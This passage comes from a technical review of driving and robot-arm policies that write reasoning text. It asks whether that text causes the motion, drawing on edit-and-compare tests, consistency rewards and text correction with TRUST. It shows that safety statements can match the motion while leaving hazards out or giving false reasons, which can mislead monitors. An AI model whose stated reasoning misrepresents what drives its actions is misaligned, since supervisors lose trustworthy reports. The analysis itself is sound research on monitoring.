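| Alignment only | 26% | 30% |
| Correction only | 52% | 40% |
| Both | 66% | 52% |

Correcting the text helped a great deal even without alignment, so the motion already depended on the text before the noise training. Alignment raised success by an average of 5 points when the policy used its own text and 13 points when GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the text. The larger gain with corrected text would be expected if alignment makes the arm follow the text more closely, but the comparison covers only two tasks.

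The text from GPT-5.6 Sol was also closer to a steering command than to a reason, because it gave the gripper's displacement, rotation and state, which left little for the action expert to determine. The equivalent for a car would be a statement that in four seconds it will be 20 metres ahead and moving at 3 metres per second. A supervisor could check that prediction but could not tell from it whether the car had detected a pedestrian. Zhang and colleagues list subgoals and longer plans as future work.

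### Choosing a motion while the robot runs

SEAL, Wu and colleagues' method, works with plans in ordinary language and needs no alignment training. The policy lists the steps of the task, marks the finished ones and writes the next, such as "pick up the soup". SEAL then samples up to ten motions for that step and simulates each up to the point where the policy would next write text. GPT-4o compares the final images with the plan and passes or fails each motion. The robot executes the first motion that passes, without waiting for the rest.

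If one sampled motion carries out the step with probability p, and the simulator and GPT-4o make no mistakes, the chance that at least one of ten independent samples works is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

If each sampled motion independently has probability p of fitting the plan, the chance that at least one of ten samples fits is 65% when p is 0.1, about 10% when p is 0.01, and zero when the policy never produces a suitable motion. Sampling therefore helps most when the policy can already do what its plan describes but does so unreliably.

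The results below are for a policy trained on the largest of three sets of demonstrations. Both columns use the same policy.

| Test | Without SEAL | With SEAL |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 89% | 97% |
| Reworded instructions | 86% | 95% |
| Objects described differently | 81% | 91% |
| Extra or replaced objects | 91% | 98% |
| New background and camera angle | 25% | 45% |
| New combinations of learned tasks | 38% | 53% |

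When the policy had learned from the smallest set, SEAL did not help with new combinations (16% success, against 18% without it). Even with the largest set, the policy almost always failed at some combinations. Success at putting the milk and the tomato sauce in the basket rose only from 2% to 4%.

A real robot would probably see smaller gains. SEAL predicted each outcome in a copy of the simulation it was being tested in, so its predictions were exact. Once a motion passed, the researchers set all ten copies to the state that motion had reached. The robot could in effect try a step ten times and keep a successful attempt. Outside a simulation, it would need a learned model of its surroundings or a detailed digital replica, and errors in either could make a bad motion look good. GPT-4o also made mistakes, especially when something blocked the view or when it had to judge whether the gripper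 was touching an object.

Checking takes time too. The average time per step rose from 147 milliseconds with one sample to 347 with ten. Each GPT-4o query took 7 to 10 seconds, although the queries ran in the background while other samples were still running. An arm can pause for a check between picking up the soup and placing it in the basket, but a car approaching a pedestrian can't wait that long.

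*Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (Kwok, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes CoVer-VLA, which also selects among sampled motions but compares them with the user's instruction, not with reasoning the policy has written. Before the robot starts, a vision-language model rewords the instruction in eight ways. The policy samples five motions for each wording. A verifier trained with a contrastive loss scores all 40 motions against the original instruction, picks the wording with the best average score, and then picks the best motion for that wording.

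On simulated tasks with deliberately difficult instructions, this raised π0's success rate by about 16 points from 41.5% in familiar settings, and by about 31 points from 29.7% in unfamiliar ones. The verifier adds only about 8 milliseconds, but sampling 16 motions from π0.5 takes 445 milliseconds, compared with 56 for one.

Zhang and colleagues describe CoVer-VLA, one of their baselines, as supervising the match between reasoning and action. It succeeded in 40.9% of the standard VLABench trials, compared with 51.8% for CoRAct. Because CoVer-VLA's verifier reads the instruction, this result does not show whether training the noise fits motion to reasoning better than selecting among samples does. A comparison with SEAL would have tested this more directly.

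### The case for freezing the text

With the text frozen, a policy that writes "yield" and drives on can't raise its match reward by writing "proceed" instead. If it drives on in every sampled trajectory, they all get the same failing score under a pass-or-fail reward, which leaves the policy unchanged. Training then fails to fix the mismatch, but a monitor can still flag it. Alpamayo's action expert also starts from noise, so developers could in principle try the same approach on a car.

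Freezing also makes the agreement rate easier to interpret. In the 100-scene example, we couldn't tell from the rate alone whether the text or the motion had changed. If the text can't change, every gain on the same scenes comes from the motion. In normal operation, the texts can still differ after training because a robot that moves differently also sees different things.

### The case against

If training changes only the motion, errors in the text remain, and a motion trained to follow the text will follow those errors too. Trinh and colleagues measured how wrong reasoning affects DeepThinkVLA, which was not trained in the way CoRAct trains a policy. They left the instruction correct but swapped the names of objects in the policy's reasoning, so that "turn the knob on the stove" might refer to a cream cheese box instead. Success on LIBERO-Goal fell from 97.3% to 76.5%. In two failures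 they inspected, the arm acted on the object named in the altered text.

Whether fitting the motion to the text helps depends on how often the text is right when the two disagree. Suppose they disagree in 30 scenes, and exactly one of them is right each time. If the text is right in 24, making the motion follow it corrects 24 scenes and spoils 6. If the text is right in only 12, the same change corrects 12 and spoils 18. In Wu and colleagues' familiar tasks, the plans were always right, which suits this approach well. In the street scenes with painted hazards, however, the policy trained with Pinocchio sometimes reacted to hazards that its text did not properly identify. Making the motion follow that text might have removed those reactions.

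Correcting the text therefore complements this approach. TRUST, the method of Karnik and colleagues, leaves the policy's weights unchanged and uses a separate model to estimate, as each word appears, whether the finished reasoning will be correct. When the estimate is low, TRUST steers the policy towards words that raise it. For Alpamayo-1.5, this increased the share of correct texts from 75.9% to 90.0% and reduced collisions in 300 difficult simulated scenes from 15.3% to 10.7%. For DeepThinkVLA, correct claims about whether the gripper held an object rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, but task success did not improve. Better text helps only if the motion responds to it correctly, and CoRAct tries to train that response.

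The frozen action generator also limits how far the motion can change. Gökmen, Topcu and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies*, found that a confident policy turns most noise samples into nearly the same motion. For a version of π0.5, changing the noise by one unit moved the action by about a thousandth of a unit per dimension on average. On a set of difficult tasks, the policy reached the goal 5.3% of the time, and two existing methods that steer the policy by changing the noise raised this to just over 7%. Nudging the generator's internal state towards an externally supplied target position at every denoising step raised the rate to 20.6%.

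CoRAct uses a different noise method from those, and its policy may respond more strongly to noise. Still, correcting a few millimetres is easier than making an arm reach for a different object. Even Gökmen and colleagues' stronger method can only raise the probability of motions the policy can already produce. If a frozen driving policy never brakes in a certain kind of scene, neither method can make it stop, even when its text contains a clear plan to stop.

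## Testing whether the text changes the motion

Car A, which reads its text, and Car B, which ignores it, behave identically until someone changes the words. In an intervention test, the tester edits the text or the image, keeps everything else the same, and measures how the motion changes. The test works on any policy whose motion step receives the text, regardless of the loss or reward used in training.

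### The procedure

Manalu and colleagues first run a driving policy normally and save its text and trajectory. They then insert a different text and have the policy produce a new trajectory from the same images, past motion and random seed. The insertion itself could alter the trajectory, so before trying a different text, they reinsert the policy's own text unchanged. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, made the same check on three driving policies, and reinserting the text changed nothing in any of 24 experiments.

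Some edits change the stated decision. The tester has a language model rewrite the sentence with a different manoeuvre, such as "nudge left" instead of "nudge right", uses a fixed template to deny that the manoeuvre is necessary, or substitutes a decision from another scene. Other edits remove the meaning by deleting the text or replacing it with filler of the same length.

A network can react to new wording even when the meaning stays the same. Manalu and colleagues therefore also insert a paraphrase of the original text and subtract its effect:

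Δ = d(edited text) − d(paraphrase)

Here d is the mean distance between the new trajectory and the original one. To compare policies, they blank the cameras, measure how far the trajectory moves, and divide Δ by that distance. Because d is a distance, speeding up and slowing down can give the same value, so the tester also has to check that the car followed the new text.

In the last step, Manalu and colleagues erase the object named in the text from every camera frame, along with its shadow and reflections, and have the policy generate a new text and trajectory. For example, if the car slowed because of a pedestrian, the new text should no longer mention one and the car should no longer slow.

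The numbers in this example are invented. A car is travelling at 8 metres per second towards a pedestrian on a crossing 18 metres ahead. The policy outputs "slow down for the pedestrian". The table shows how far the car would travel in each run.

| Run | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | Mean shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 7.0 m | 12.0 m | 15.0 m | 16.0 m | – |
| Paraphrase | 7.0 m | 12.2 m | 15.2 m | 16.2 m | 0.15 m |
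| "The crossing is empty, so keep speed" | 7.2 m | 13.0 m | 17.0 m | 19.4 m | 1.65 m |
| Cameras blanked | 8.0 m | 16.0 m | 24.0 m | 32.0 m | 7.50 m |
| Pedestrian erased, new text written | 7.9 m | 15.7 m | 23.5 m | 31.2 m | 7.08 m |

The edit has an effect of 1.65 − 0.15 = 1.50 metres, or 20% of the effect of blanking the cameras. The car travels further, as it should after an instruction to keep its speed. It still brakes hard, so the images or its past motion must affect its motion more than the text does. The difference matters here because the original path ends two metres before the crossing and the edited one runs over it.

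Erasing the pedestrian from the images moves the path much more. This shows that the pedestrian caused the braking, but not that the effect went through the text, because the changed images could also have affected the path directly. An extra run could separate these two routes by erasing the pedestrian and inserting the original text. If the car still slowed down a lot, the text would have to be responsible. Manalu and colleagues let the policy rewrite its text after each erasure, so their image test doesn't separate the routes.

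### Four driving policies

Manalu and colleagues tested AutoVLA, ORION and two versions of Alpamayo on 799 scenes from the DriveLM dataset and 349 from NVIDIA's. The table gives each effect as a share of the effect of blanking the cameras, calculated from their mean distances.

| Policy and scenes | Text deleted | Filler | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Decision denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
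| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19.0% | 16.6% | 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.7% |
| AutoVLA, NVIDIA | 25.9% | 17.1% | 4.3% | 10.1% | 1.4% |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7.4% | 8.0% | 0.9% | −0.7% | 4.4% |
| Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA | 6.8% | 0.8% | 2.2% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, NVIDIA | 0.2% | 3.0% | 14.5% | 19.5% | 18.3% |

Removing the text from AutoVLA or ORION changes the motion more than altering the text's meaning does. For ORION, changing the stated decision has no more effect than paraphrasing the text.

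Alpamayo-1.5 shows the opposite pattern. Deleting its text moves the path hardly more than paraphrasing it does, while substituting text that states a different decision moves the path by 14% to 20% of the camera effect. Someone who tested only deletion would have concluded that the text has no effect. The policy's own text probably mostly repeats what the images already suggest, so deleting it removes little information, whereas contradictory text adds new information.

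These shares can make the text's influence look smaller than it is. Blanking the cameras removes the lane, the kerb and every other car, while a sentence names only the manoeuvre. A policy could therefore score well below 100% even if its text determined whether it stopped and the images determined its exact path.

Nguyen and colleagues used CARLA, a driving simulator, to check the direction of the change. On an empty road, they inserted a text about a pedestrian ahead into Alpamayo-1.5, and the distance it planned to cover in two seconds fell by 0.35 metres. A text about a car ahead reduced that distance by 0.39 metres, and a text telling the policy to accelerate increased it by 0.08 metres. When they inserted the text about a car at every step, the simulated car had travelled 20.1 metres less than usual after 5.9 seconds.

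ORION's text also affected its path, but not through the meaning of the words. Nguyen and colleagues inserted text that ORION had written before braking throughout a drive. This shortened the planned path in 81.9% of steps, by an average of 0.44 metres. The same words in random order shortened it in 81.4% of steps, by an average of 0.43 metres. Repeating the word "depicts" had almost twice the effect. Without the shuffled text for comparison, the shorter paths would have looked like evidence that ORION acts on what it writes.

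ORION's stated changes of speed matched its actual ones more consistently than Alpamayo-1.5's did, even though ORION's text had no meaningful influence on its motion. ORION's agreement ranged from 74% to 100%, depending on the scenario and distance, while Alpamayo's fell as low as 13%. One reason is that Alpamayo slowed down early and kept writing that it should slow down after it had almost stopped.

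Manalu and colleagues found a similar reversal for steering. AutoVLA's path usually ended on the side named in its text, but Alpamayo-1.5's did so in only 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, about as often as expected by chance. The measure may partly explain these low figures, because it uses the side on which the path ends. Alpamayo's text often describes a slight nudge, and over six seconds a bend in the road can move the car much further sideways than a nudge does. AutoVLA's left and right paths ended about seven metres apart, which suggests actual turns, but the route instruction it receives could have produced both the text and the turn.

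Manalu and colleagues examined between 104 and 164 objects for each of three policies. When they erased the named object, the new text stopped citing it, but the path did not always follow the new text. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5 had planned to nudge right around a stopped truck. With the truck erased, its text changed to nudging left because of another vehicle, but its path stayed about the same.

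*CausalDriveBench* reports that text influenced motion less than Nguyen and colleagues found in Alpamayo-1.5. In its tests, texts calling for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration in the same scene produced nearly identical trajectories whenever the policy had its camera images or its past motion. On an empty simulated road, the images contain little that contradicts a warning, which may account for some of the difference.

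### With and without reinforcement learning

Comparing the two Alpamayo models comes closest to testing how reinforcement learning changes the text's influence on motion, because only the newer model, Alpamayo-1.5, had been trained with it when NVIDIA released it. Denying the decision had an effect of 3.1% in Alpamayo-R1 and 18.3% in Alpamayo-1.5. Nguyen and colleagues found that inserted text affected Alpamayo-R1 three to five times less than Alpamayo-1.5, and they attribute the difference to reinforcement learning.

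A consistency reward could plausibly train a policy to base its motion on its text. A policy that ignores its text can still match it if the text is always the same in a given scene. But GRPO samples several outputs per scene, and the decision in the text may be "yield" in some and "proceed" in others. Only a policy that uses its text can match all of them. The reward would therefore encourage the policy to use its text where the text varies, and have little effect where the policy always writes the same decision.

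Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 differ in more than post-training, according to NVIDIA's own descriptions, although Manalu and colleagues describe that as the only difference. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1* (2025), which describes Alpamayo-R1 under its new name, lists Cosmos-Reason as the underlying language model and 700,000 reasoning texts as training data. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026) lists the newer Cosmos-Reason2, 3 million reasoning texts and 17 public datasets. The newer model also accepts navigation instructions such as "turn left in 200m". Learning to follow such instructions could by itself make a policy's path respond more to words.

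According to the description of Alpamayo-1.5, reinforcement learning also improved consistency by 37%. That equals the rise from 0.62 to 0.85 that the company measured on its 0.5-billion-parameter model, and there is a leftover note to update the figures once results for the 10-billion-parameter model exist.

Other kinds of reward have not shown this effect. After GRPO, Song and colleagues' reasoning policy still drove no better than one without reasoning, and masking DeepThinkVLA's text reduced performance by about as much before reinforcement learning as after it. Neither study rewarded the policy for matching its actions to its reasoning, so these results don't contradict the explanation above.

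A cleaner test would apply the same edits to one model just before and just after reinforcement learning. Foutter and colleagues had Alpamayo checkpoints from both points but used them to compare the quality of the text and the path. Outside researchers can now make their own pair with the scripts announced in NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026), which let them train Alpamayo-R1 with rewards they choose.

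### Correcting the text as the car drives

Most of these edits make the text worse, but Karnik and colleagues used their method TRUST to improve the text generated by Alpamayo-1.5. In one example, the policy's text gave a green light for traffic going straight as the reason to accelerate, although the car was turning left and its arrow was yellow. With corrected text, the policy's path slowed towards a stop, and the error of the best of six paths fell from 8.83 to 2.02 metres.

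TRUST raised the share of correct texts to 90.0% and reduced the number of clips with collisions by 30.4%, from 46 to 32 of 300 difficult clips. A second language model judged a smaller sample of texts more strictly but also found an improvement, from 67.8% to 79.5%. The policy and the scenes were the same in both conditions, so this is good evidence that the text affects how Alpamayo-1.5 drives.

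The benefit did not extend to the other clips. Over all 888, collisions fell only from 144 to 136, a difference that was not statistically significant. Subtracting the 300 difficult clips leaves 588, on which collisions rose from 98 to 104. The difficult clips were those on which the uncorrected policy had strayed more than 30 metres from the recorded path, and a second attempt at clips chosen for a bad first attempt will tend to look better. A comparison method that picked the best of four texts partly controls for this selection effect. It raised correctness to 85.9% but left collisions on the difficult clips at 46.

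It is also unclear whether the car drove more safely because its text was more accurate or because the text mentioned braking more often. On the difficult clips, the number of statements about braking rose from 2,701 to 6,066, and the total reduction in speed after such statements nearly tripled. Text that called for braking just as often, but at the wrong moments, might have prevented some of the same collisions, but Karnik and colleagues did not test this.

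### Conflicting results for one robot policy

In DeepThinkVLA, TRUST made claims about the gripper more accurate but did not improve task success, which went from 78.9% to 78.3% over 1,509 episodes. The new text did change the motion, since 68 episodes went from failure to success and 77 went from success to failure.

A smaller test of 100 episodes replaced the policy's text outright. The policy succeeded in 86% of episodes with its own text, 89% with correct text, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no text. Reversing the stated action, so that "grasp" became "release", also gave 91%. With so few episodes, the test could have missed a true effect of up to about ten points in either direction.

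Trinh and colleagues got a very different result with the same policy. They renamed the objects in the instruction, so that "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box". When the policy wrote its own reasoning from this false instruction, it nearly always failed. They then gave it the reasoning it would have written for the original instruction, but left the false instruction in place.

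| Instruction | Reasoning text | Success on LIBERO-Goal |
|---|---|---|
| True | Policy's own | 97.3% |
| True | Objects renamed | 76.5% |
| Objects renamed | Policy's own, written from the false instruction | 11.5% |
| Objects renamed | Text for the true instruction | 59.3% |

The success rates in the last two rows differ by 47.8 points. All ten tasks improved, by 10.0 to 86.7 points. If the motion had depended only on the images and the instruction, replacing the text should have made no difference. Success was still 38.0 points below the normal rate, a larger gap than the 5 to 15 points Trinh and colleagues had predicted before the run.

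The results conflict mainly because the policies had different information available besides the reasoning text. The ten LIBERO-Goal tasks share one scene, so the images don't show which task the robot should do. When Trinh and colleagues falsified the instruction, only the reasoning text named the right goal. Karnik and colleagues left the instruction intact and mostly corrected claims about the gripper, which the cameras also show. In the terms used earlier for joint losses, the text carried a lot of information beyond the observation in the first study and almost none in the second.

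Trinh and colleagues compared a correct text with one that named the wrong object throughout, while Karnik and colleagues compared the policy's usual text, which was often already correct, with a better one. Some of the 47.8 points may therefore come from removing a harmful text rather than supplying a useful one. Trinh and colleagues point out that running the false instruction with no text would separate these effects.

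Their own measured effects are smaller where the scene or instruction leaves less for the text to determine. In earlier runs with a true instruction, renaming objects in the text lowered the score by 19.3 points on LIBERO-Goal but by only 3.2 to 6.2 points on the other three LIBERO suites. The average drop over all four was about 8 points. When Karnik and colleagues falsified object names, the change was +1 point, with a plausible range from −5 to +7. Given the different tasks and edits, the two studies' findings are closer than their headline results suggest.

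Karnik and colleagues also compared the stated intention with the movement of the gripper. About 81% of the texts included an intention to grasp or release. Over the next ten steps, the gripper moved as stated in 9.0% of these cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9%, and stayed still in the rest. Timing may explain the cases where it stayed still, because "pick up the soup" can describe the current task long before the fingers close, but it less easily explains the opposite movements.

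TRUST raised the first figure to 14.0% and lowered the second to 10.4%. The share of texts followed by any finger movement stayed at about 24%. Much of the better match may therefore have come from the text describing the motion more accurately, rather than from the gripper starting to follow the text.

### Training without the text

In the training comparison described earlier, Song and colleagues measured a driving score over three seconds in simulation. The full policy scored 92.4 out of 100, compared with 92.6 without reasoning text and 92.5 without reasoning text or images. The score fell to 79.2 when they kept the reasoning and images but removed the written account of the car's speed, past motion and route.

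As Manalu and colleagues objected, comparing separately trained policies can't show whether a policy that writes text uses it. But Song and colleagues also edited the full policy's text while the policy ran. It scored 92.2 when they replaced its stated decision with an incompatible one from another scene, and 92.3 when they replaced the images with those of a contradictory scene.

These are scores rather than distances between paths, so small changes in motion could have cancelled out or failed to lower the score. The image result also shows a weakness in the procedure of Manalu and colleagues. This policy barely reacts to its cameras, so the effect of blanking them is close to zero, and dividing by it could make even a trivial response to the text look large.

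A further edit shows that the policy relied instead on its recorded past motion. When Song and colleagues mirrored that motion, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right, the planned manoeuvre also reversed. In every case they inspected, the text still contained a correct argument for the original direction.

### A planner that has to obey stated facts

A developer can also design the system so that the text's influence on the motion is known in advance. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen driving planner that writes no text. A separate vision-language model lists facts about the scene, such as a red light, the distance to its stop line and the length of free road ahead. A simple program then rejects any candidate path that conflicts with these facts, and the planner chooses among the rest. If this check makes the car stop short of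 a red light, the log records the light as the reason.

On a benchmark of difficult scenes, the check raised the driving score from 41.2 to 43.6. It also scored 3.5 points higher than the same check using facts from another scene. The strictest comparison switched to the planner's next-best path in exactly the same frames, without consulting any facts. The check's advantage over this comparison was 2.0 points, with a plausible range from −0.1 to +4.2, so some of the gain may come from abandoning a bad first choice, whatever the reason given. With exact facts from maps and annotations, the advantage was 3.6 points and clearly above zero.

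The check changed the path in 1,221 frames, and the simulator confirmed the stated fact in only 40% of them. A reader of the log would know exactly which fact made the car change its plan, but that fact would often be wrong. The log also can't explain a hazard that the model missed, because a fact the model never stated can't change the path.

Jain and colleagues also gave the facts to a learned component that ranked the candidate paths. Removing the facts changed its choice in more than a third of frames, so it was certainly using them. But it scored 35.5 with the facts and 36.7 without them, a difference small enough to be chance. As with DeepThinkVLA, the text could change the motion without improving it.

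### Limits of editing the text

Editing the text can make it contradict the images, which rarely happened in training. The test then measures how the policy handles a contradiction, and the policy may use its text differently when the text and images agree. Alpamayo was also not trained on CARLA's artificial images, which probably made it worse at interpreting them, so Nguyen and colleagues treat the size of their effects as an upper limit.

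How the text is inserted can also affect the result. In the study by Trinh and colleagues, the markers around the inserted text appeared twice instead of once. They compared the inserted and normal versions on only one action at one moment, found a small difference, and did not measure the effect on task success.

If changing the text doesn't change the motion, that doesn't prove the text is useless, because the text and the images can each be enough to determine the motion. Nguyen and colleagues inserted "road is clear, accelerate" into Alpamayo-1.5 while an obstacle stood in the simulated road. With its own text, the policy always stopped. With the false text, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the road in three of four. The false text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane, so a test that used only that scene would have missed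 the effect seen in the other two.

Editing the text also does not remove much of the policy's information. The record of the car's past motion may already show it braking. Alpamayo's action expert also reads the language model's stored state for the images, and the stored state for each word can contain image information too. The policy may have chosen a manoeuvre in the stored image state before writing anything, as the language models studied by Cox and colleagues often seemed to do with their answers. Even when an edit changes the motion, the policy may have made the original decision before writing the text, and the text may only have passed it on.

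Finally, most of these edits change the decision rather than the reason for it. On the empty road, Alpamayo-1.5 slowed by almost the same amount for an imaginary pedestrian as for an imaginary car. The command to brake may have been the only cause of the slowing in both cases. A researcher could test the reason separately by keeping "slow down" and changing only the reason given after it, for example from a pedestrian to a billboard. If the car braked just as hard for the billboard, its motion would depend on the stated decision but not on the stated reason.

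## What a safety statement from a trained policy shows

A safety statement is reasoning text that names a hazard, says there is none, or commits the policy to a cautious action. For example, "I will brake for the pedestrian" names a hazard and commits the policy to braking. A supervisor can use this statement to predict what the car will do, to explain why, or to learn that there is a pedestrian. If the statement is wrong, the supervisor may also want to correct it and have the car act on the correction. Each use requires different evidence, and most consistency training directly improves only the prediction.

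### Forecasting the motion

A forecast is good if it is right more often than a guess made without the text, regardless of what produced it. The table covers the same 100 scenes with a real hazard, and any text without "I will brake" counts as a forecast that the car will not brake.

| | Before training | Text fitted to the motion | Motion fitted to the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy writes "I will brake" and brakes | 60 of 90 | 60 of 60 | 90 of 90 |
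| Policy does not write it and does not brake | 10 of 10 | 40 of 40 | 10 of 10 |
| Correct forecasts | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| Hazards for which the policy announces braking | 90 | 60 | 90 |

Before training, a supervisor who ignored the text and always expected braking would be right in 60 scenes, so reading the text adds only 10 correct forecasts. After either kind of training, forecasts based on the text are always correct. But if training changed the text to fit the motion, the policy passes 40 hazards without braking or saying that it should, and each of these counts as a correct forecast.

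The match rewards of Alpamayo-R1 and DriveMA and the noise training of Zhang and colleagues all train this property. The forecast is most useful to people, since a monitoring program can read the trajectory itself. A sentence can also cover a longer period than a trajectory. "Wait until the crossing is empty" might cover 20 seconds, while Alpamayo-R1's path covers about six, so a match with the path tests only about the first six seconds of the commitment.

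### Explaining the cause

Car B, which ignores its text, could also brake in 90 of 90 cases. Showing that the text explains the action therefore requires intervention tests that edit the image, the stated decision and the stated reason separately.

No training method described so far guarantees a good result on those tests. The "follow" examples of hybrid training come closest, and a consistency reward may help where the policy's text varies. There is fairly good evidence that Alpamayo-1.5's motion responds to the decision in its text, but hardly any that it responds to the reason the text gives.

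### Reporting a hazard

A test of a policy's hazard reports has to compare them with the actual scenes, including scenes without hazards. Suppose the policy in the example also drives through 900 hazard-free scenes. In 45 of them it writes that it will brake for a hazard, and it brakes in 15 of those 45.

Over all 1,000 scenes, the policy now announces braking 135 times, and 90 of those announcements (67%) concern a real hazard. Fitting the motion to the text leaves that share unchanged. The policy then brakes every time it says it will, including for hazards that don't exist, so needless braking rises from 15 scenes to 45. Fitting the text to the motion raises the share to 60 of 75 (80%), but the policy stops announcing 30 real hazards that it announced before. A supervisor therefore needs to know both the share of reported hazards that are real and the share of real hazards that the policy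 reports.

A policy's description of a hazard can be useful even when the car does not act on it. In the inserted-hazard test of Foutter and colleagues, two policies described a fallen cyclist but failed to slow down. A separate emergency brake that reacted to the text could have stopped the car. For this use, a policy that describes a hazard without acting on it is better than one that stays consistent by leaving the hazard out.

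The training that helps here rewards accurate descriptions. For example, NVIDIA grades the reasoning, Yang and colleagues reward correct scene fields, and Pinocchio uses two checks against the image.

A second model can also screen the text while the car drives. Karnik and colleagues tested TRUST in this role on 730 texts from Alpamayo-1.5, of which a judge model had marked 24.1% as wrong. TRUST flagged 86.4% of the wrong texts and 10.3% of the right ones, so about 73% of the flagged texts were wrong, as were about 5% of those that passed. That 5% is much lower than the original 24.1%, but still high for a statement such as "the crossing is empty". On a smaller sample marked by another judge model, TRUST caught only 71.2% of the texts marked wrong.

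### Text a person can correct

Karnik and colleagues split this use into two questions. Correctability is whether someone can detect and fix incorrect text, and actionability is whether the fix changes the robot's motion as intended. Actionability requires the intended change because a policy can react to new text without following it.

In DeepThinkVLA, for example, the text affected the arm's actions, but a person could not have used it to steer the arm. When the researchers replaced the text, the gripper command changed in 18.6% to 26.7% of the affected action chunks. It changed in 19.1% with correct text and 22.2% with gibberish. None of the replacements measurably changed how far the gripper approached its target, and the largest average difference was 1.3 millimetres.

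Alpamayo-1.5 responded better to corrections, and so did the robot arm that Zhang and colleagues trained to follow movement text. They call such text "a general interface for guiding physical behavior". That description fits their results for text about displacement and grip, but they have not yet tested plans in ordinary language.

Time is another limit. With TRUST, Alpamayo-1.5 needs about 2.3 seconds per step on a data-centre chip, during which a car travelling at 8 metres per second covers about 18 metres. A person would take even longer to make a correction. Human corrections in a car therefore suit slow decisions, such as whether to pass a parked lorry, but not sudden ones, such as how to react to a pedestrian who has just stepped out.

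### Statements that a match does not test

A rule that compares the stated decision with the trajectory leaves much of a safety statement unchecked. "The path is clear, so I will keep my speed" passes whenever the car keeps its speed, even if the path is blocked. It is also harder for a judge to confirm from the image that the path is clear than that a pedestrian is present, because the judge has to rule out everything that might be in the way.

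The policy's stated reason can also be something real that is irrelevant to the decision. In one of Karnik and colleagues' examples, Alpamayo-1.5's stated reason was to keep its distance from a stopped van blocking the road ahead. The van was in the next lane, and the corrected text gave a bend in the road as the reason to adjust speed. A car that slows for the van can follow the same path as one that slows for the bend, so checking that the reason matches the action doesn't show which reason is right. Judges that use the image also have difficulty with this. The researchers told theirs that lane mistakes were the most common kind.

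Images from a single moment cannot establish a claim about recent events, such as "The pedestrian has just cleared the crossing", even if it is true. The judge could mark such claims as unclear, and Karnik and colleagues then left them out of the score. A high score for correct reasoning therefore does not cover every reassuring statement a policy may make.

The policy may never mention the hazard. *Alpamayo-R1* shows a construction site where the model, after supervised training only, described normal driving and overlooked the barriers. If its path also continued normally, the description and the path agreed. In a scene from Karnik and colleagues, the text described a stopped vehicle that wasn't there and called for a nudge left around it, but omitted the stop sign ahead. Nudging left would have satisfied a rule that checks whether the action matches the text.

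Finally, a policy can state an unsafe plan and carry it out. Alpamayo-1.5 stated a plan to accelerate through a junction because of a green light that did not apply to its lane. If the car had accelerated, the policy would have earned the full consistency reward. A supervisor who knew only that the policy's actions match its stated plans could not have told whether this plan was safe.

### From the predicted path to the driven one

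Almost all the agreement scores so far compare the text with a predicted trajectory, which is several steps removed from the car's actual movement. *Alpamayo-R1* applies reinforcement learning to the motion tokens, not to the path that the action expert generates on the road, although the agreement may well carry over to that path. In simulation, a separate controller then follows the path as closely as the vehicle's dynamics allow.

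A policy that replans often can fail to do what it says even when every path it plans matches its text. Suppose a policy writes "I will stop for the pedestrian" and outputs a path that keeps its speed for one second and then brakes to a halt. Half a second later it plans again, with the same text and another path that brakes after one second. The car drives only the first half-second of each path, so it can reach the crossing without braking.

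Karnik and colleagues checked whether the car actually slowed after each statement that mentioned slowing, stopping or yielding. They compared its speed over the half-second before the statement with the lowest of three half-second averages in the second after it, and counted the statement as followed if the speed had dropped. This test is lenient because the lowest of three averages can be slightly below the earlier speed by chance.

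The reported results are totals, not the share of statements that the car followed. With TRUST, the car made more braking statements on the difficult clips, and the slowing per statement rose by about 27%, so the additional statements came with additional slowing. But the car's average excess speed over the recorded drive fell only from 2.57 to 2.27 metres per second.

For the robot arm, DeepThinkVLA's statements about releasing were the least reliable guide to its motion. After the policy wrote that it would release or open, the gripper opened in 8.7% of cases and closed in 23.7%. A plausible statement can therefore reveal little about the movement that immediately follows. These results do not show that a consistency reward fails in execution, because DeepThinkVLA's reinforcement learning rewarded task success.

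A policy's stated decisions may also keep matching its trajectories in unfamiliar places while its descriptions of the scene become less accurate, so checking only the match could miss the decline. Foutter and colleagues trained their policies on American roads and tested them on both American and German ones. The share of Pinocchio's scene descriptions that matched the image was 74.0% in the American test and 69.2% in the German test, while the match between meta-action and trajectory fell only from 83.5% to 82.5%. For the policy trained with the other judge, the two measures fell by 5.0 and 2.7 points, respectively.

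### What developers claim and what they have tested

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* lists several advantages of reasoning text, including "the potential for runtime safety cross-checks and monitoring" and better interpretability through "human-readable decision rationales". It also credits the consistency reward with "improving the trustworthiness of the model's reasoning–action coupling".

The first claim is cautious, and a cross-check only needs text that is informative about the scene or the motion. The second is true if it means that people can read the text, but a rationale usually means the reason for a decision, and NVIDIA's rewards do not test whether the text gives that reason. The claim about trustworthiness rests on the rise in the match score, which is evidence that the text can be trusted as a forecast of the predicted path.

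The paper includes closed-loop tests and warns that good open-loop results don't always carry over to them. In 75 difficult simulated scenarios, the reasoning policy had a close encounter in 3%, compared with 4% for a policy trained only on trajectories. The 25% reduction reported in the abstract is therefore a difference of roughly two scenarios instead of three, well within the reported uncertainty. The drop from 17% to 11% in drives that left the road is more convincing. None of these measures compares what the policy wrote with what the car then did.

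A direct test of safety statements would run one policy through the same scenes before and after consistency training, and check each statement against the real hazards and the executed motion. None of the studies described here does this, and possibly no published study does. NVIDIA's construction-site example compares a single scene before and after post-training. Afterward, the model's stated plan was to nudge right to avoid the obstacles, but the paper attributes this improvement to the reasoning reward, not the consistency reward.

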